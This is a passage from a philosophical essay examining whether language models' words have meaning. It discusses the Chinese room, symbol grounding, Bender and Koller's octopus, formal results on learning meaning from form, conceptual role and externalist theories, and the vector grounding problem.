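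Chalmers gives a better reason for treating networks separately. A program like Schank's works on symbols such as ELEPHANT, which are also what is supposed to have meaning. Inside the machine, ELEPHANT has only its shape, so the charge that the symbol is empty has some force. In a neural network, the rules apply to units and connections that nobody expects to mean anything individually. Any meaning would belong to patterns of activity across many units, and the internal structure of those patterns affects what happens next. The fact that the individual numbers are meaningless therefore doesn't show that the patterns are.

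Language models fall somewhere between the two. Their token numbers are as arbitrary as ELEPHANT, but after the first step the network works on vectors whose positions reflect how people use the words. A man who ran Llama 3.1 by hand would find no rule about any Chinese character. For each token, he would have to do about two arithmetical operations with each of the model's 405 billion weights, which would take him roughly 26,000 years at one operation per second. Chalmers mentions the worry that our intuitions break down when the procedure is so complex. It's harder to judge whether this calculation produces understanding than to feel sure that a man shuffling cards produces none.

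Still, a trained network runs as an ordinary program, so if Searle's third step is true, it applies to language models even though they learn their rules from data. Replacing rule books with networks makes the step less obvious but doesn't refute it. Where the rules came from matters more to the next argument, which concerns the link between symbols and things.

### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) asks readers to imagine learning Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every word they look up is defined in more Chinese characters, which they then have to look up too. Harnad thinks this would be difficult for someone who already has a language. Cryptologists have managed something like it with ancient scripts, but they knew a first language and a good deal about the world. He thinks it would be impossible for someone with no language at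 all.

Harnad argues that a purely symbolic system connects symbols only to other symbols, and that following connections among unexplained symbols never leads to an actual thing, such as a horse. Any meaning the symbols have must therefore come from somewhere else. It may come from a reader, as with the words in a book, in which case Harnad calls it "parasitic" on the meanings in the reader's head. Or it may come from a connection to things that is not itself made of symbols.

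Harnad then tries to build such a connection in three stages. A system first needs what he calls iconic representations, inner copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses. These are enough for judging whether two horses look alike, but not for recognising a horse, because there are endlessly many horse-shapes and they blend into the shapes of mules and donkeys. For that it needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever it might confuse with them. (Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples paired with names.) Once "horse" and "stripes" are attached to such representations, words can do the rest:

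$$\text{zebra}=\text{horse}\ \&\ \text{stripes}$$

Somebody who has never seen a zebra, but can recognise horses and stripes, could identify one at first sight after learning that a zebra is a horse with stripes. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", and Harnad expects most of a language to be grounded this way.

Harnad judges grounding by behaviour, so a grounded system should be able to tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He adds that passing this test would not guarantee meaning as a person experiences it, but would be as close as anyone can hope to get. He therefore offers machines a route to meaning that Searle rejects. A camera can be part of the solution, provided the system learns to pick out horses with it.

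The most promising reply is that a dictionary is a poor stand-in for a language model's training text. A dictionary defines each word once or twice, whereas the patterns in a large body of text reflect some of the structure of the world. A learner with enough text has much more information than Harnad's reader, though all of it still comes from text.

Harnad's zebra example also supports the other side. If most words can inherit their grounding from other words, a system that has learned how words relate may need only a few connections to the world to ground many of them. Harnad also did not count neural networks as symbol systems, because their internal patterns don't combine by the rules of a formal syntax, so his argument applies more clearly to the text that goes into a language model than to the model itself.

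### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller turned the grounding problem into an argument about training. In symbols, their definition makes meaning a relation

$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

which pairs the expressions in $E$ with the communicative intents in $I$. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. This takes more than knowing the language. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to realise that it means putting a hand inside a coat.

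Bender and Koller argue from this definition that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. Meaning links expressions to something outside language, but the model receives only expressions, which they say do not carry enough information to reconstruct the link. The argument depends on this last claim, which they support with a story.

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages, and A is satisfied. But when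 a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

Searle stipulated that his room gives perfect answers, but Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. One of its suggestions was to take a stick, punch the bear and "run faster to the store". They also gave it "Three plus five equals", and its completions included seven, six and ten. They argued that no pure language model could solve this arithmetic problem.

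The arithmetic prediction failed almost at once. In the same year as the octopus paper, OpenAI published GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text and could add two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few examples. Current models also give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can reply that current chatbots have learned from more than form, which by their definition includes examples that people have labelled with semantic relations, photographs, and records of whether a conversation succeeded. That is a fair defence for chatbots, but it doesn't explain GPT-3's ability to add.

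Bender and Koller cannot easily reply that the octopus had never read about bears while the models have, because they insist that the amount of text is irrelevant. They argue that people keep having new things to say, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that memorising is the only alternative to understanding. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that language models are too small to memorise most of their training text and must find some way of guessing. Llama 3.1, for instance, was trained on about 37 tokens for every weight it has. To predict well when it cannot memorise most of the text, a network has to learn regularities that also hold for sentences outside its training data.

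The phrase "sufficiently sensitive" is also worrying, because one can always say that a test the model passed was not sensitive enough. Bender and Koller do name one test that a text-only system can't pass. Their octopus could not pick out the coconut from a row of objects. But a model that takes in only text can't see the objects, so it would fail whether or not it knew what "coconut" refers to.

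### Matching words to pictures without a key

In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to indicate which words go with which pictures. The model is then asked how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. They call the test ridiculous, and intend it to be, because the training data lacks the information needed to connect words with pictures.

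Søgaard's reply is that it may not be missing. People write about the same world that cameras record, so the relations among words may resemble the relations among images closely enough for a program to fit one to the other. Suppose a machine has worked out from text how similar three colour words are in their use, without knowing which colours they stand for, and has measured how far apart three colours are in the output of a camera:

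| Distance between words | Distance between colours |
|---|---|
| A and B: 2 | red and orange: 2 |
| A and C: 3 | red and blue: 3 |
| B and C: 4 | orange and blue: 4 |

The distances agree only if A is "red", B is "orange" and C is "blue", so the words can be matched without anyone pointing at anything. If all three distances were equal, any of the six assignments would fit, so the method needs an irregular structure. Real vocabularies have plenty of irregularity, but the match between text and images is only approximate.

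Much of Søgaard's evidence comes from translation. Researchers have trained models separately on two languages and then extracted a dictionary by aligning the two sets of word vectors, without using any translated examples. He argues that this would have been impossible if the models had learned only syntax, or only how words relate to other words. He seems wrong about relations among words, which are all the method needs if "dog" is related to "bark" as *Hund* is to *bellen*. The resulting dictionary joins two of Harnad's merry-go-rounds, in which symbols lead only to other symbols, but connects neither to the things the words refer to.

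Bender and Koller knew of the translation work and conceded that if it ever became as accurate as translation learned from paired sentences, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. They also suggested that accurate translation may not require understanding, which would resolve the apparent contradiction. But anyone who accepts this can no longer use accurate translation as evidence that a model has learned meaning, or translation mistakes as evidence that it hasn't.

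Alignment with images is more relevant. Søgaard cites studies in which simple mappings connect the vectors of language models with those of vision models. Some of these studies start with a few known pairs, and others with none. He claims only what he calls weak reference, which is reference to a representation of the world, such as a vision model's, rather than to the world itself. Even that challenges Bender and Koller's argument, because if a program can recover which word goes with which kind of picture, text carries more information about reference than they allowed. It would not follow that the language model itself refers to anything, because in these studies an additional procedure does the matching.

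Landgrebe and Smith (2023) object in *Why machines do not understand* that Søgaard overlooks the difference between language as people use it and the inert strings of symbols left on hard drives and in books. That difference is real and may well matter to whether a machine *means* anything. But we can't infer from it how much a learner can recover from the strings, and people have recovered a good deal from ancient writing on clay tablets.

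### What a learner can prove from assertions

Bender and Koller's programming example makes the question of how much a learner can recover from text in principle precise enough for mathematics. They imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never shown any of it running, and ask whether it could predict what a new program will do. Critics pointed out that programmers write tests, such as a line that sets `x` to 3 followed by a line asserting that `x` equals 3. Since people write tests that they expect to pass, the text contains hints about what the code does. Bender and Koller agreed, but thought that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret the tests.

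Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, give the learner something better than tests. It may ask an oracle, an imaginary source of perfect answers, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. If $[\![e\mid\kappa]\!]$ is the value of expression $e$ in context $\kappa$, the oracle returns

$$\aleph(e,e'\mid\kappa)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }[\![e\mid\kappa]\!]=[\![e'\mid\kappa]\!]\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

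The learner uses the oracle to turn each expression into a representation, $\mu(e)$. A second procedure, $\delta$, which has no access to the oracle, then takes two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If $\delta$ is correct for every pair of valid expressions in every context, the learner has *emulated* the meaning of the language. The learner must do this for every language in a given class, since the language isn't specified in advance.

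Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation is possible for languages that are "strongly transparent", where an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Arithmetic is an example, since 2+6 is always 8. In their proof, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until the oracle confirms that one equals the expression, then uses that string's position to represent the expression. If "8" is the first string equal to "2+6", it is also the first one equal to "4+4", so both expressions get the same number. The search always ends because every expression equals itself.

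The learner finds out which expressions agree but not what they stand for, which is less than one might want from the word "meaning". If a language about the moons of Jupiter had the same pattern of agreements, the oracle would give the same answers. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is the link to things in the world, an ungrounded system lacks it in a direct sense. They were asking whether such a system could even imitate having the link.

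Their second theorem is negative. It concerns a family of languages whose programs test whether a written number $n$ is smaller than a hidden number $M$. Each language has its own $M$, which may be infinite, and the text never reveals it. The learner has to work out when the expression "n is smaller than M" has the same value as "True". Suppose it asks the oracle about $n=10$, $n=500$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$, and the oracle answers each time that the two values are the same. Then $M$ may be infinite, or it may be 1,000,001. The two languages differ as soon as $n$ exceeds a million, but the learner gets the same answers from both, so it forms the same representations for both. Asking about larger numbers doesn't help, because the learner can ask only finitely many questions and the languages may still differ beyond the largest number it tries. No learner can therefore emulate every language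 in the family.

The proof is correct, but it has little to do with form. A learner that could run the programs and see their output would find out from each run whether one particular $n$ is smaller than $M$, which is exactly the information the other learner got from the oracle. It couldn't identify an infinite $M$ from finitely many runs either. Both learners face the old problem of inferring a rule about infinitely many cases from a finite number of them, and access to the world doesn't solve it.

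The standard is also very strict, as the authors acknowledge. Emulation allows no mistakes in any context, however remote. If $n$ is at most a million, the learner can learn all it needs with about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Even fluent English speakers make mistakes about very long sentences.

Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages. They think natural language has a counterpart to assertions, because people mostly try to say true things, so "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" tends to turn up when the two cats are the same. But natural language is far from transparent, since words like "she" and "that" change their reference from one sentence to the next, often because of something in the room and not in the text. They expect this to make learning harder, and so expect their negative result to carry over. But ordinary text also contains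 explanations, stories and corrections, which may help in ways that a list of equalities doesn't. Merrill and colleagues leave room for such sources of information, and for a standard that tolerates some errors.

One experiment is consistent with the first theorem but suggests a weaker version of the second. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) describes models trained only on expressions from an artificial language of logic. When the language was strongly transparent, the models learned to compare the expressions and work out their values. When the researchers removed transparency and kept everything else the same, performance dropped substantially. This suggests that dependence on context makes meaning harder to learn from form, but the drop falls short of the impossibility described by the second theorem.

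### Which evidence bears on which argument?

Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, distinguishes two attitudes to language models. "Axiomatic rejection" holds that they cannot understand because they lack something that understanding requires. The "duck test" holds that they understand if they behave as though they do. Trott cites Bender and Koller as a clear example of the first, because they say that a system trained only on form has "a priori" no way to learn meaning. But they also make a claim about behaviour when they say that the octopus in their thought experiment would fail to help someone facing a bear.

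One of the two claims can be true while the other is false. Searle's argument is about whether the system understands, and no answer a model gives could count against it, because the man in the room already answers perfectly. Challenging it requires disputing the third step or the view of content behind it. Bender and Koller's prediction and the theorems of Merrill and colleagues are about what a system can get right. Good performance by a model trained on text alone is therefore evidence against the prediction, and it shows that the worst case in the second theorem need not be the usual one. Harnad's problem involves both performance and understanding. We can test whether a system can pick out a horse, but he admits that success would not guarantee meaning as a person experiences it.

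Someone whose predictions about a model's output have failed can still maintain that the model understands nothing, but the argument then gives no reason to expect mistakes. Searle's Chinese room doesn't help a researcher judge whether a model's sentence about Anna's wink is correct. The octopus thought experiment helps somewhat, because it draws attention to what the notes leave out, such as whether Anna had dust in her eye.

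## How could words learned only from text have meaning?

The arguments from the room, the dictionary and the octopus all place meaning outside the text. Other theories place more of it in the relations among words, or in the history and customs of the people who use them, which makes it easier to argue that a language model's words have meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

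### What makes something a postage stamp?

Bender and Koller argue that their octopus doesn't know what "coconut" means because it has never come across a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that this argument assumes a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. "Justice" has no physical referent, and nobody has ever seen an aphid-sized accordion, but both expressions mean something.

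Their best example is the postage stamp. Most people would picture a small piece of gummed paper, but they could also recognise a stamp made of glass, a stamp larger than a house for very large packages, or a dab of pheromone used by intelligent ants. They can do this without having considered such stamps before, so the stamps they have seen can't determine the word's meaning. Roughly, a postage stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. The concept depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and changes with them. Once people could pay by credit card, for example, everyone knew they could buy stamps that way.

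Philosophers call this conceptual role theory, the view that a concept's meaning is its role in a person's thinking, above all the inferences that connect it with other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill use the example of $f=m\cdot a$. The equation states how force, mass and acceleration are related without defining any of them, and most people who use it couldn't say what a force ultimately is. If this theory is right, the connections between words are most of what there is to learn, even though, as Harnad complained, a dictionary leads only from words to more words.

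A language model could learn meanings from text because people's concepts shaped that text, much as gravity shapes the moon's movements, and astronomers can infer gravity from those movements. Piantadosi and Hill also mention a mathematical result about systems that change over time: an observer who records a single quantity can sometimes reconstruct several. For example, a record of a pendulum's positions is enough to work out its speeds, though not its colour. They use the comparison to argue that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover from text, and it supports that limited claim.

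If Piantadosi and Hill are right, finding out whether a model's words have meaning requires examining how its internal states relate to each other. Its design, training data and training task are not enough to tell. This conflicts directly with Floridi's approach, since he argues from the kind of system a language model is. Piantadosi and Hill also treat meaning as a matter of degree, with reference as one optional part of a concept's role. "Water" already meant something before chemists discovered H₂O, and the discovery added to that meaning. Similarly, the octopus has part of the concept of a coconut but lacks the part about what coconuts look like.

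Floridi and colleagues reply that Piantadosi and Hill conflate whether models contain systematic relations among representations with whether those relations amount to human meaning. They accept that models obviously contain such relations. But they argue that the conceptual roles in people's heads rest on bodily experience and a community's norms, so the same relations without that basis would not amount to human meaning.

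As it stands, this reply begs the question. Human concepts rest on bodily experience, but they also rest on neurons, and few people would conclude that meaning requires neurons. To exclude the model, a critic has to show that experience makes conceptual roles meaningful, which Piantadosi and Hill deny. If the point is only that a model's concepts differ from human ones, Piantadosi and Hill already agree, since they claim that the two are alike in many respects but not all.

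A better argument for Floridi's side starts from the fact that Ohm's law, $V=I\cdot R$, has the same form as the equation for force. Someone who met either equation with unfamiliar letters could not tell whether it was about pushing carts or about electric current. More equations would narrow down the possibilities, but relations among symbols might never reduce them to one. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes a related point about inferentialism, the view that meaning lies in the inferences people draw. Even on that view, the paper argues, a sentence like "this is a cat" has to link what people perceive to what they say and do. A word's full role would then run from perception through inference to action, and a text-only model would have only the inference.

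How much is missing depends on the word. The middle part is nearly all of the meaning of "prime number" but rather little of the meaning of "itch". "Wink" is closer to "prime number" than one might expect. A wink can look exactly like a twitch, but it is deliberate and meant for somebody, and people write a great deal about that difference.

### Can a learner find the inferences in the text?

Conceptual role theory helps the model only if text contains enough information about which inferences are good. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that under certain assumptions it does. They showed that someone who knew only how probable each text was could work out which sentences entail which. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is.

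They begin with a very simple speaker, who picks at random among the true sentences and the option of stopping. Suppose the speaker is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two, and the language has just two sentences: $A$, "I have at least two cats", and $B$, "I have at least one cat". Someone with two cats has three options at each step. Someone with one cat can only say $B$ or stop, and someone with no cats can only stop. The probabilities that a text begins with each pair of sentences are

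$$p(AB)=p(AA)=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac19=\tfrac1{27}$$

$$p(BA)=\tfrac1{27},\qquad p(BB)=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac19+\tfrac14\right)=\tfrac{13}{108}$$

After $A$, the speaker is exactly as likely to say $B$ as to repeat $A$. By the theorem, this happens if and only if $A$ entails $B$. After $B$, the speaker is more than three times as likely to repeat $B$ as to say $A$, so $B$ doesn't entail $A$.

Real people don't pick true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about "Gricean" speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who prefer sentences that tell the listener more and take less effort. For these speakers, $x$ entails $y$ if and only if

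$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

where $\$$ marks the end of the text. The left side compares going on to say $y$ after $x$ with stopping after $x$. If $x$ already entails $y$, then $y$ tells the listener nothing new, and only the effort of saying it matters. The same is true of saying $y$ a second time, so the two ratios are equal.

The assumptions are strong. The model has to match the probabilities of all texts perfectly, and the speakers must say what they believe and gain nothing by repeating themselves. The formula also uses $p(yy)$, the probability of the same sentence twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare in real text that training does little to make the model's estimate accurate. Estimating the probabilities by counting sentences would take far too much text for longer sentences. Merrill and colleagues estimate that it would take about $10^{10}$ sentences of text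 for four-word sentences, roughly what GPT-3 was trained on, and about $10^{17}$ for ten-word sentences. A model can do better than counting because it generalises to sentences that weren't in its training data, but Merrill and colleagues doubted in 2022 that existing models did this well enough.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The scores separated entailed sentences from the rest well above chance, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. The theory says that speakers avoid entailed sentences, yet these were usually more likely to come next. People repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something. In books, news, reviews and other texts, the researchers found that between 2 and 19 sentences in every thousand were entailed by the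 five before them, whereas Gricean speakers would, on a cautious estimate, produce fewer than one in 20,000.

This counts against the theory of speakers more than against the idea that text contains information about entailment. Models that were better at predicting text also tended to do better on the reversed test. But a test that works only when reversed is weaker evidence than one that works as predicted, and sentences joined by "and" or "or" followed the original direction. Even a perfect result would concern only relations among sentences, since a learner could discover that having two cats entails having one without learning what a cat is.

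### Talking about Peano without knowing who he was

Perhaps a speaker doesn't need to know what a cat is to refer to cats. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A friend, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved this.

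Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it contained the same mistake. His only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. But his message is a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam used cases like this to argue for externalism, the view that reference doesn't depend on what a speaker believes or can recognise. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that goes back to Peano.

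Putnam added that speakers defer to experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech. Putnam also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical composition. "Water" refers to that liquid there and to H₂O here, and did so even before anyone knew chemistry. Since people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences about "water", inferences alone cannot determine what the word refers to. This is a problem for conceptual role theory if the theory is meant to explain reference as well.

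Suppose a model is trained on the sentence Luke read. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that it receives more than form, because the words in the training text have a history that connects them to Peano. Neither the model nor Luke has access to that history. In their view, whether the model can refer to Peano depends on whether it belongs to the community whose use of "Peano" goes back to him.

They leave this open, and the hardest question is whether a word refers only if the speaker intends it to. Luke can't be relying on an intention to refer to whoever proved the theorem, because then he would be talking about Gödel. He also doesn't need any explicit thought about his speech community, since small children use words to refer without one. But he may need an implicit intention to use the word as other people do. Ants have no such intention, and it is unclear whether language models do.

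*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes this objection. Externalism implies that Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, but it doesn't imply that he can do so without intending to. The objection seems right, and Mandelkern and Linzen's last thought experiment doesn't answer it. They imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth with only a text screen, and who learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would agree that Izzy's words refer to things outside. But Izzy obviously wants to get out, so although the case shows that a speaker can refer to things without having sensed them, it doesn't show that a speaker can refer without intentions.

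A defender of the models could cite Piantadosi and Hill, who think that language models have intentions of a modest kind. On their view, a model's words come from internal states with conceptual roles, and the model probably does some implicit planning. The case for reference would then depend on conceptual role theory after all. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Mollo and Millière argue instead that even text-only models may have the right relations to the world.

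It is also somewhat unclear what a model inherits. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) grants that the history of words may connect a model's output to earlier human uses, but objects that externalism's description is incomplete. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves raise the difficulty that a model's training text comes from many communities. For example, "football" refers to different games in Manchester and Dallas, and a model has learned from both. They reply that people also belong to several communities, though fewer.

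Floridi and colleagues come close to this view, since they allow that the people who wrote the training text can ground a model's sentence about Paris. But they hold that an output nobody reads is a string that still needs a human to give it meaning. Luke's message is about Peano even if nobody ever opens it, and if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about models, an unread output may also be about something.

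They separate the question of whether a model's words refer from the question of whether the model itself refers. For the product of interpretation, it is enough that the words refer. If a researcher's notes mention Anna and the model replies that Anna was signalling to her partner, "Anna" in the reply can refer to her through the notes, much as Luke picked up "Peano" from a single sentence. The reply is then true or false of Anna, however much or little the model understands about her.

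### Does correct use need grounding?

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that language models have no grounding problem to solve. He traces the problem to a theory of mind, associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which thinking is computation with symbols in an inner language. Nobody consciously uses such symbols, so it is reasonable to ask how they come to mean anything. English words raise the same question only if one assumes that meaning is a mapping from expressions to things.

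Gubelmann prefers to see language as a social practice, in which conventions determine when it is correct to say something. "Hello" is an easy case because it doesn't stand for anything. A person who says it to arriving guests but not to departing ones has understood it, and the word needs no further grounding. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) summarises the consequence for models, which is that the norms of a practice leave traces in the training data and a model can in principle learn those norms.

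Gubelmann also has a good reply to the octopus thought experiment. Most people couldn't explain how to fight off a bear with two sticks, but nobody doubts that they understand English. If the octopus also tapped a cable between two world-class bear fighters who talked only about fighting bears, it could give excellent advice from the extra text alone. Anyone who still thinks the octopus lacks something is not objecting to its performance. Gubelmann calls this remaining objection the philosophical version of the problem, and he thinks it would disappear if theorists gave up the picture of meaning behind it.

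Using words correctly may still require a connection to the world. "Hello" is a favourable example, but part of the convention for "That's an elm" is to say it of elms. A text-only model can learn a lot about when people say this, but it could not apply the convention to actual trees.

Floridi and colleagues instead object that people use language models within a practice, but the models don't take part in it. Gubelmann appeals to Brandom's account of assertion as commitment, but Floridi and colleagues hold that only a conscious agent can make commitments. They conclude that models can hallucinate but can't lie.

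One of their own examples illustrates the distinction. Air Canada's chatbot described a bereavement refund policy that didn't exist, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline, not the chatbot, liable. But the example also supports Gubelmann, because the chatbot's words had a definite enough meaning to create an obligation for a company that had never approved them. The customer had to read the words, but couldn't have given them just any meaning. So the norms of a practice can give words a meaning even when whatever produced them doesn't take part in it.

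Floridi and colleagues also overstate how obvious it is that a model never responds to reasons. They argue from how training adjusts the weights, but the weights stay the same during a conversation. If a researcher points out that Anna's partner bid low, a model may withdraw its reading of the wink and cite the bid as its reason. This response has at least the outward form of what Brandom requires. Floridi and colleagues need their premise about consciousness to dismiss it as imitation, and many people who hold a use theory of meaning would not accept that premise.

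Their argument about commitment over time is stronger. A person who told her colleagues on Monday that Anna was signalling has to defend or retract that claim on Friday. A model that starts a new conversation on Friday has nothing to retract, unless added software has stored what it said. It also loses nothing if it turns out to be wrong. This seems to be a real difference between a model and a participant, but it concerns the act of interpreting, not the meaning of the sentence about Anna, which is the same on both days.

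### Patterns without a speaker

The idea that meaning is use can also lead to a much less generous view of the models. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs reject Bender and Koller's sharp division between form and meaning. They argue that people's use of language leaves patterns in text, so a system that models those patterns also models meaning, though only in part and with distortions. Most of what people do with language happens outside the text. They still deny that the models understand anything, because they think the patterns explain the output better than understanding does.

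Durt and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question from a pandemic survey, which asked whether respondents had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. GPT-3 produced an answer about feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. Readers can easily sympathise with this answer, although nobody had the experiences it describes. Durt and colleagues compare language to a glove shaped by the hands of many speakers. A person who talks has a hand in the glove, while a language model moves it empty. Readers assume there is a hand because people normally understand a text partly by attributing it to an author. The illusion also works partly because people themselves rely so heavily on clichés.

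This explains the pandemic answer convincingly, since many people had written much the same thing, but it is less convincing when an answer has to be correct and nobody has written it before. Durt and colleagues say that models recombine old patterns into new text, which they compare to a collage. But most ways of recombining them produce nonsense. A model that usually produces sensible combinations must have learned a lot about which ideas belong together, and Piantadosi and Hill would count that as part of what the words mean.

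In *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?*, Krämer (2025) compares large language models to written arithmetic. A child doing long multiplication gets the right answer by arranging digits in columns, without thinking about quantities or knowing why the method works. Krämer calls such procedures "meaning-blind" and considers this a strength, because they let people do difficult things without interpreting every step. In a language model, she argues, distances between points take the place of relations of meaning. The machine calculates with the tokens of a page that people read as words and sentences. She describes distributional semantics as a minimal version of the use theory of meaning, since it leaves out what people are doing when they say something.

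The comparison with long multiplication is helpful, but someone who understood numbers invented that method and made sure its steps would lead to correct answers. Nobody did this for language models. Krämer herself suggests that a model trained on enough writing about Europe could estimate the distance between Palermo and Berlin even if no text mentions it. If the model does so because training has arranged its vectors a bit like a map, then calling it "meaning-blind" is less conclusive than it seems. The calculation uses only numbers, but in that case they are arranged according to where the cities are, and knowing where places are is a large part of knowing geography.

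Legg, in *Peirce and Generative AI*, would call a map an icon. In the theory of signs developed by the philosopher Charles Peirce, an icon shares the structure of its object, an index has an actual connection with its object, like a pointing finger, and a symbol depends on convention, as most words do. All three work together when people learn about something new. Legg imagines finding a bright pink beetle and naming it. At first the name is an index, tied to the beetle on the ground. Descriptions of its colour and habits are icons taken from experience. As other people find more beetles and correct the descriptions, these grow into general symbols. Meaning is therefore public and never quite finished. (Democritus's word "atom" meant something indivisible, and it survived the splitting of the atom.)

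Legg thinks that language models have captured symbols but lack indices and icons. The claim about indices is plausible for text-only models, because the chain of speakers that leads back to Peano is only an indirect connection and Peirce wanted a direct one. The claim about icons is much weaker, because vectors arranged like a map seem to fit Peirce's definition of an icon. Legg replies that the structure in a model doesn't have the force of logic. The evidence is that an early version of ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself and then that there was no way to know whether he dies, and that GPT-4 scored 64% on a test of propositional logic. These results from models of 2023 and 2024 are a poor basis for a claim about what language models can represent.

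The disagreements about text-only models thus come down to a handful of premises:

| What meaning is | Verdict on text-only models | Premise most open to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A concept's role among other concepts | Their words have part of the meaning they have for people | Relations among concepts are enough, without perception or action |
| Reference through a community's history | Their words may refer, whatever the model knows | The model belongs to the community, or intends to use words as it does |
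| Correct use under shared norms | Lack of grounding is no obstacle | A learner can get the norms from text without the situations they apply to |
| Commitments a speaker must answer for | The model means nothing by its words | Only a conscious agent can respond to reasons |
| Patterns of use | Readers find meaning in the output, but the model has no understanding | If patterns explain the output, understanding plays no part in it |
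| Symbols, indices and icons working together | The model has symbols only | The structure inside a model is not an icon of anything |

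## Does the argument hold for systems that also see, act and learn from results?

Floridi's 2023 claim was about systems that work on the structure of texts. Leading models now do much more. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière first circulated their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem* a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and in a 2026 post they describe what has changed since. Models take in more than text, and many systems combine one or more language models with search, external memory and the ability to run code. Some, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, also control robots, and learn from images, language, readings of a robot's own posture and records of movements.

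Suppose a model writes a program, runs it, gets an error message, changes a line and runs it again. If developers also reward it in training when the finished program passes its tests, it learns from what programs do as well as from what people have written about them. The network still turns everything into vectors and produces one token after another. It may therefore still be fair to say that the model works with "formal structure", but "of texts" is now too narrow, because the model also works with the results of running programs. Whether this weakens Floridi's argument depends on what he thinks is missing from text alone.

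### Five things called grounding

Harnad complained that a dictionary leads only from symbols to more symbols. Language models compute with vectors, but going from vector to vector seems no better, and Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. They found that researchers use "grounding" for five different connections, which they illustrate with the word "dog":

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
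|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Inner records of how dogs look, sound and feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs, for instance in a database |

Mollo and Millière argue that only reference solves the problem of words being defined solely by other words. An inner picture of a dog is another representation, so we still have to explain what makes it a picture of dogs. The same goes for a database entry or another speaker's idea. Relations among words could also fit more than one world, so something outside those relations has to determine that the words are about ours. This counts against Harnad's own solution of attaching symbols to categories learned from the senses.

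Mollo and Millière imagine an implant called a sensorigraph, which records everything a person perceives and does from birth. Engineers train a network on the recordings of millions of people until it can continue any of them convincingly. The network would connect "dog" with barking, fur and the movements of throwing a stick. But it would only have learned to continue recordings of other people's dealings with dogs, much as a language model learns to continue their writing. Mollo and Millière conclude that rich sensory data are neither sufficient nor necessary for reference.

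### How training could make a state about something

The version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* published in February 2026 sets two conditions for reference. An inner state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

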